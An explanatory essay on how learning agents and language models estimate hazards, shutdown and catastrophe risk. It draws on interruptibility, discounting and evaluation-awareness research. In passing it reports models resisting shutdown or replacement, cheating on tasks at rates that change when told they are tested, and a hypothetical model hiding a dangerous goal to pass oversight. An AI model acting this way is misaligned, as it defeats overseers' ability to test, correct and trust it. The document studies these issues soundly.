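Sometimes designers don't want a learner to take a hazard into account. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong give an example in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). A robot can either sort boxes in a warehouse or go outside to carry boxes in. Carrying boxes in is more important and earns a larger reward, but when it rains, a person has to stop the robot and bring it inside. The robot may learn that going outside earns little reward and stay in the warehouse even on dry days.

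Whether this happens depends on how the algorithm values the next state. Suppose the robot earns a total reward of 1.2 if it stays inside. Going outside earns nothing in itself, but the robot then earns 2 for carrying a box, unless a person forces it to turn back, which happens half the time and earns it nothing. The algorithm Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot takes next, even if it is forced, so it values going outside at 1 on average and the robot stays in. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state, whether or not the robot gets to take it, so it values going outside at 2 and the robot goes out.

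Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. They prove that Q-learning has this property, as long as the interruptions still leave the agent enough opportunity to explore. Sarsa doesn't have it, but a simple modification of Sarsa does. The result treats an interruption as a change in what the agent does. If a programmer instead recorded each interruption as the end of the episode, Q-learning would also value going outside at 1.

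In this example, Q-learning makes the robot overestimate its own future reward. Its estimate for going outside is 2, but it actually earns 1 on average there, so it would collect more reward by staying in. The designers accept this error because they don't want the robot to learn to avoid places where people can stop it. When the robot can really be destroyed, they usually want it to take that risk into account, since otherwise it will keep going over the cliff.

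### Patience when the hazard is unknown

An agent should also value a delayed reward less if it may die before collecting it. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, use this idea to connect discounting with survival. An agent that can't die and discounts by a factor of 0.99 per step values each way of behaving exactly as much as an agent that doesn't discount but has a 1% chance of dying at each step.

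A constant discount factor therefore corresponds to a known, constant hazard. If the hazard per unit of time is λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which shrinks by the same proportion in every step. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 what changes if the agent doesn't know λ. Suppose its prior for λ is exponential with mean k, so that higher hazards are steadily less likely. Averaging e^(−λt) over this prior gives

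chance of surviving to time t = 1/(1 + kt).

Psychologists call discounting of this form hyperbolic, and many experiments have found it in people, monkeys, rats and pigeons.

We can get the agent's expected hazard after it survives to time t from Bayes's rule. The prior is proportional to e^(−λ/k) and the likelihood of surviving is e^(−λt), so the posterior is proportional to e^(−λ(t + 1/k)). This is again an exponential distribution, and its mean is

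k/(1 + kt).

If k is 1/2, this equals 1/(t + 2), the same estimate as Laplace's rule gives after t steps. These are the results for an agent that knows the hazard is 0.05 and for one that only expects it to be 0.05 on average:

| Time survived | Expected hazard, known | Expected hazard, uncertain | Initial chance of surviving this long, known | Initial chance of surviving this long, uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
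| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 0.7% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.00098 | almost 0 | 2% |

The uncertain agent should be more patient about distant rewards, because if it is alive to collect them, the hazard was probably low.

This can explain choices that look inconsistent. Fedus and colleagues describe a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million now. But if he offers $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. Suppose the promise has an unknown hazard of failing, with an exponential prior whose mean is 0.2 per day. Waiting until tomorrow leaves only an 83% chance of being paid, so the immediate million is better. But if the promise holds for 365 days, the expected hazard falls to about 0.003 per day, and waiting one more day for the extra $100,000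 is worth the risk.

When day 365 arrives, a person who has updated on the promise holding for a year will still want to wait. Someone who hasn't updated will also have planned to wait, but will now put the chance of payment the next day at only 83% and take the smaller sum. The inconsistency comes from ignoring the year in which nothing went wrong, not from hyperbolic discounting itself.

Fedus and colleagues tested the idea in a simple environment called Pathworld, where an agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, so longer paths have larger rewards but expose the agent to danger for longer. Each episode has a new hidden hazard, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05. The researchers trained the agent without any danger but with hyperbolic discounting, then compared its estimates with what the paths were worth when it could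 die. Its average squared error was 0.002, while agents with a single discount factor had errors of at least 0.566.

The advantage depended on a good prior. When the agent assumed a mean hazard of half the true value, its error rose to 0.814, higher than with the best single discount factor. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, hyperbolic discounting was only slightly better than the best single factor tested, with an error of 0.235 against 0.266. In Atari video games, a hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 games. But an agent that learned with many discount factors and acted on just one did about equally well, so the improvement seems to have come from learning with many factors, not from acting on hyperbolic values.

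### Agents that can run out of resources

The danger to a company that can go bankrupt or an animal that can starve depends on what it has left, whereas the hazard in Pathworld doesn't depend on how rich the agent is. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents with a budget that rises and falls with their rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. The agent knows all the probabilities from the start, so it learns nothing from surviving, and its behaviour changes only because its budget and remaining time change.

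In one of their examples, an AI assistant is helping a person whose patience is limited. It can choose between three responses:

| Response | Possible changes in satisfaction | Average change | Average with 10 points left and one round to go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

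When the assistant has plenty of satisfaction points left, it gives the moderate answer. With 10 points and one round left, it gives the extreme one, because it can't lose more than the 10 points it has. It therefore treats a loss of 100 the same as a loss of 10, though the person may suffer the full 100. With few points but many rounds left, it asks for more detail, because even a 5% risk of losing all the later rounds is too high.

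This makes it hard to discourage the extreme answer with penalties. If the designer changes the worst outcome from −100 to −1,000, an agent with 10 points left will behave as before. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to make a safe alternative more attractive instead. In the last round of this example, a bonus of more than 8 points for asking for more detail would be enough.

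## Language models: what they can know about shutdown and catastrophe

A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT is also trained by a process that continues after the model fails, but most people use the model only after training is over. Training produces a large file of numbers called weights, which computers use to continue whatever text they receive. In ordinary use, conversations don't change the weights. A developer runs many copies at once, and each starts a conversation with the same weights and a new text, which may include the developer's instructions, a user's question and notes from earlier sessions.

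A model has no record of how its earlier conversations ended unless someone supplies one. It can know about shutdown only from its training data, its instructions, and any logs it can read. All of this is testimony, and most of it concerns other models, just as the roulette player watched other players die.

Testimony can still support a good estimate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announces their retirement on a page called *Model deprecations*. The page covers 11 retired models with a date in their names. Anthropic retired them between 12 and 26 months after that date, with a median of 14 months. The median may be a little low because it leaves out models still in service.

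Suppose a model will be in service for 14 months, with the same number of conversations in each. One in 14 of its conversations will take place less than a month before its retirement. With only this information, the model should put the chance of retirement within a month at about 7%, and over its whole time in service it will be right on average. AIXI would grow more confident of its survival with every month it survived, but this model gives the same answer in the thirteenth month as in the first because its weights have not changed in between. It can do better only if its instructions include today's date or an announcement, such as Anthropic's tentative plan to keep Claude Fable 5.2 in service until at least 9 November 2027.

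### Retirement, pauses and deletion

When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, but the weights still exist. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company lasts, so that it could make them available again. Other developers may not have made such a promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

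A model can keep running even after it is retired. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Opus 3 would therefore be wrong to conclude that it hasn't been retired just because it is answering a question.

Whether a model has survived such an event depends on what we are asking about. It could be this run, meaning one process working on one text. It could be this model, meaning the service that people use under one name, or it could be the weights:

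| Event | This run | This model | These weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A conversation ends | Ends | Continues in other conversations | Survive |
| An operator pauses a process and later resumes it | Continues after a gap | Continues | Survive |
| The developer retires the model and keeps the weights | Ends | Stops, but could return | Survive |
| The developer deletes every copy of the weights | Ends | Ends | Destroyed |

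Only a permanent shutdown is like the deaths in earlier cases. A system that resumes after a pause can read about the pause in a log, so it can count its pauses as a species can count its near misses. If it has resumed after 20 pauses, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 22 chance that the next one will be final. The system can never read a record of its final pause, but as with the firing squad, this doesn't distort the estimate.

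What a model counts as its own ending depends on its training. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five openly available models on statements about what "I" refers to. Some versions learned that they were their weights, so they would end only when no copy of those weights existed. Others learned that they were one running process, so they would end when it did, even if another process replayed the same text. The rest learned that they were a family of related models, a goal or a set of preferences.

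Before this training, the models almost never said that an identical copy was themselves. Afterwards, versions that identified with their weights said so in 70% of answers, while those that identified with a single process never did. They all learned this from 1,200 short dialogues, not from any experience of being copied or stopped.

A model therefore has to decide what "I" refers to before it can estimate its risk. Suppose an operator has a 50% chance of stopping the model's process tonight and a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever deleting its weights. The model's chance of ending tonight is 50% if it is the process and at most 0.1% if it is the weights, even though the operator's behavior is the same in both cases.

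We also can't tell how likely a model thinks its ending is from whether it calmly accepts or resists shutdown. When Anthropic interviewed Claude Opus 3 about its retirement, the event was hardly in doubt, and the model wrote that it was at peace with it. Anthropic warns that the interview setting can bias such answers. In other experiments, models have sometimes resisted being shut down or replaced. Hao and Ho found that what a model resists depends partly on what it has learned to call "I".

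### Whether the conversation is a test

A model that depends on testimony also has to judge whether it is true. Researchers often study shutdown by telling a model, in an invented scenario, that somebody is about to replace it. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and announcements of an imminent shutdown appear in one test in 100 and one real conversation in a million. Among a billion conversations, about 10,000 tests and 1,000 real conversations would contain such an announcement. A model that reads one should therefore assign a probability of about 91% to being in a test, where the shutdown is probably fictional.

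Repeating a test makes it even more likely, by this reasoning, that a conversation with the same text is a test. Hao and Ho gave each scenario to each version of a model 64 times. If a real user sent exactly the same text once, 64 of the 65 conversations that began with it would be tests. The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions agree here because the tests and the real conversation are all in one world, like the two packs of wolves in one forest.

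Models can attempt such reasoning when asked. One user asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was that their conversation was a test, and it answered 35%. It said that ordinary users seldom ask such questions, but that the months of believable notes on the user's computer would have been hard to fake. The user then asked what the self-indication assumption would imply. The model guessed that tests with this kind of question outnumber real conversations by about 1,000 to 1, which gives a 99.9% chance of a test. It then compared only conversations that also had detailed notes, and lowered its estimate to 45%.

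The model sensibly compared itself only with conversations that contain the same evidence, which is close to Neal's rule of using everything one remembers. But it had no data on how many such conversations exist. It also raised its answer from 35% to 45% without learning anything new about the user, so neither number deserves much trust.

Researchers have measured how well models recognise tests when they do have evidence. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, but also 5.4% of real conversations. Whether the model should act on such a label depends on how common tests are. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, only about 1.8% of the conversations it labels as tests really are. A model that behaved recklessly whenever it suspected a test, because it assumed nothing was at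 stake, would then nearly always be doing so with real users.

OpenAI also replayed real conversations, replacing the model's original answers with newly generated ones. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these replays as tests, nearly the same share as for real conversations. Models therefore seem to recognise tests by their artificial content, and tests built from real conversations contain little of it.

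Suspicion of being tested has become more common among language models. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that the rate of voiced suspicion rose from 1–2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for some experimental models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

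Researchers can also look for signs that a model suspects a test but doesn't say so. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. These percentages aren't comparable with Hobbhahn's, and cheema complains that they don't show whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse.

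The evidence on that question is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

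In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite gap, with all six models they studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring made a large difference, and the model did better when the stated purpose was correct and worse when it was false. Test results can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in use.

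### What a clean record supports

People have used language models on a large scale since late 2022, and no AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe. Some people take this as a sign that none will, which is the same form of argument as the survivor's. If h is the chance of failure in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is again (1 − h)ⁿ.

For large n, that chance is 5% when h is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. After 1,000 trials without a failure, for example, the bound is 0.3%. If h were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials would be less than 5%. The probability that h is below 0.3% also depends on the prior, so it need not be 95%.

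It isn't obvious what should count as a trial of AI. If we count conversations, n is enormous and the upper bound on the risk from each one is tiny, but people will soon have another n conversations. If the risk is at the bound, the chance of at least one catastrophe in those conversations is 95%. If we count years, the bound after four years without a catastrophe is an annual risk of 53%, and at that risk the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next four years is also 95%. Laplace's rule, which gives an estimate instead of an upper limit, puts the chance at about 50% for the next n conversations and 44% for the next four years.

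These numbers show how little the record alone can rule out. They aren't forecasts, and hardly anyone would accept them as such. Anyone confident that the next four years will be safe must be relying mainly on other evidence.

### Prior confidence and self-driving cars

Engineers who test self-driving cars have the same problem, because fatal accidents are so rare that convincing evidence of safety takes a very long time to collect. In 2013, Americans had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, their makers would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)).

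*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to take prior confidence into account as well. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible death rate. Few engineers could justify one, and when there are no failures to learn from, its details strongly affect the answer. The paper's method needs only part of a prior, such as an engineer's being 90% sure, before any road tests, that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers.

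Infinitely many priors fit this statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least support to the claim the engineer wants to make. Here, that prior puts the 90% on cars exactly 100 times safer, and the other 10% on cars only just more dangerous than human drivers. Cars that narrowly miss the standard are the hardest to tell from safe ones, whereas a few million clean miles would quickly rule out extremely dangerous cars.

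The rest is Bayes's rule. The engineer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the cars are safe enough, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the record has to favour safety by only 19/9, or about 2.1 to 1. An engineer who starts out only 10% sure has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a record that favours safety by 171 to 1. These are the miles that each would need:

| Confidence before road tests that the cars are 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death needed to claim they are as safe as people |
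| --- | --- |
| 90% | 69 million |
| None stated, 95% upper bound | 275 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The method also limits what testing can show. If the engineer's prior belief is only about cars 100 times safer than people, no number of clean miles will support a claim that her cars are 1,000 times safer, because she has given no reason to think such cars are possible.

We can apply the same method to AI. Suppose someone starts out 90% sure that the annual risk of a catastrophe is practically zero, and wants to be 95% sure that it is no more than 1%. She will need about 74 years without one. The first four years raise her confidence only from 90% to 90.4%.

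Her 90% therefore needs good support of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a self-driving car could come from a simple, separate system that stops the car safely, because engineers can check it much more thoroughly than the software that learned to drive. Anthropic similarly assesses whether a model is likely to attempt something harmful and whether the company's monitoring and security would stop it.

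### When the next system is different

The 3/n bound assumes a constant chance of failure. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), road tests support a claim about a car's reliability only if the car runs the same version of the software, and every new version needs some new road tests. AI companies replace their models quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and the two cheated at quite different rates in peralice's experiment.

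A new model may also have abilities that its predecessors lacked. If no earlier model could help anyone design a new disease, we can learn nothing from their clean record about a model that can. Companies test for such abilities, but the tests can stop being informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the latest model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but doubted that a method based on gradual comparisons would catch a sudden jump in advance.

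Changes in how people use a model matter too, even if the model stays the same. If people used to check each answer and now let the model work alone for a day, the old conversations are not trials of the new use.

The bound also assumes that trials are independent. If the same flaw affects whole batches of 1,000 conversations, so that either every conversation in a batch fails or none does, a million clean conversations count as only 1,000 trials, and the bound rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 1,000. This is a serious concern for language models because every copy of a model has the same weights. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference for cases like this, where one failure may make the next more likely.

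### The case for reassurance

Someone reassured by the history of AI can point to more than an absence of catastrophes. In most fields, small accidents are more common than large ones, so a dangerous technology should produce many warnings before a disaster. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, makes a careful argument of this kind. Anthropic thinks its earlier models were too poor at concealment to hide a dangerous goal across a vast number of conversations. People would probably have noticed signs of such a goal, but nobody has. Anthropic's way of building models therefore seems to produce ones without such goals, and it built Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way.

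OpenAI has direct evidence that experience with one model can carry over to the next. It replayed past conversations with a new model and used the results to predict how often that model would misbehave in each of 20 ways after release. Half of the predictions were within a factor of about 1.5 of the true rate. The bound strictly applies only to an unchanged system, but it would be unreasonable to ignore everything people have learned from earlier systems.

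The political scientist John Mueller (2026) lists a century of predictions of doom in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. After the First World War, the British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979, the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving inescapably towards a nuclear war. Mueller compares these predictions with the current claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade.

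This gives us a reason to discount confident predictions of disaster, and it isn't merely a result of our having survived. If Europe had been ruined, plenty of people would still have been alive to record that the prime minister was right. But a forecast of 10% is much harder to discredit. If the risk were 10% per decade, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would still be about 96%.

OpenAI's method is similarly limited to failures common enough to appear in a sample. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but should happen about 100 times in a billion.

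Anthropic describes the main weakness of its own argument as the possibility that a model might have a dangerous goal, decide that it can't risk getting caught, and behave well for many months. Suppose a model with such a goal has a 90% chance of revealing it within a year. A year of good behavior then cuts the odds that the model has the goal by a factor of ten. But if the model can hide the goal indefinitely, it will behave well all year whether or not it has the goal, so the odds stay the same.

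Anthropic thought this very unlikely for its earlier models. But it gave their good record less weight than before, because Mythos Preview improved on its predecessor more than earlier models had on theirs. Four months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Failures short of a catastrophe should therefore weigh heavily in estimates of catastrophic risk. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It did so because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though the record of catastrophes had not changed.

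### A record that a failure would end

A clean record so far is no weaker as evidence just because an AI catastrophe that killed everybody would leave nobody to count it. Nearly everyone now alive was born before language models came into wide use, just as Leslie's prisoner existed before the shots were fired. The 3/n bound is therefore the same whether or not a catastrophe would leave witnesses.

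Selection can also make a clean record misleading without killing any observers. Zhao and colleagues point out that a fatal accident might force a company to redesign its cars, making the earlier data obsolete. Suppose a company changes the software after every death without making it safer, and restarts its mile count from zero. If its cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers, each new count has a 5% chance of reaching 275 million miles without a death. The company will need about 20 attempts on average, but it is sure to succeed eventually.

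A developer could make the same mistake with AI if it withdrew each model after a serious failure and judged the next one only by its own clean record. This is like restarting every agent that dies until it gets through ten rounds. To avoid the mistake, an analyst has to include the withdrawn models' failures, unless there is good evidence that the developer fixed their causes.
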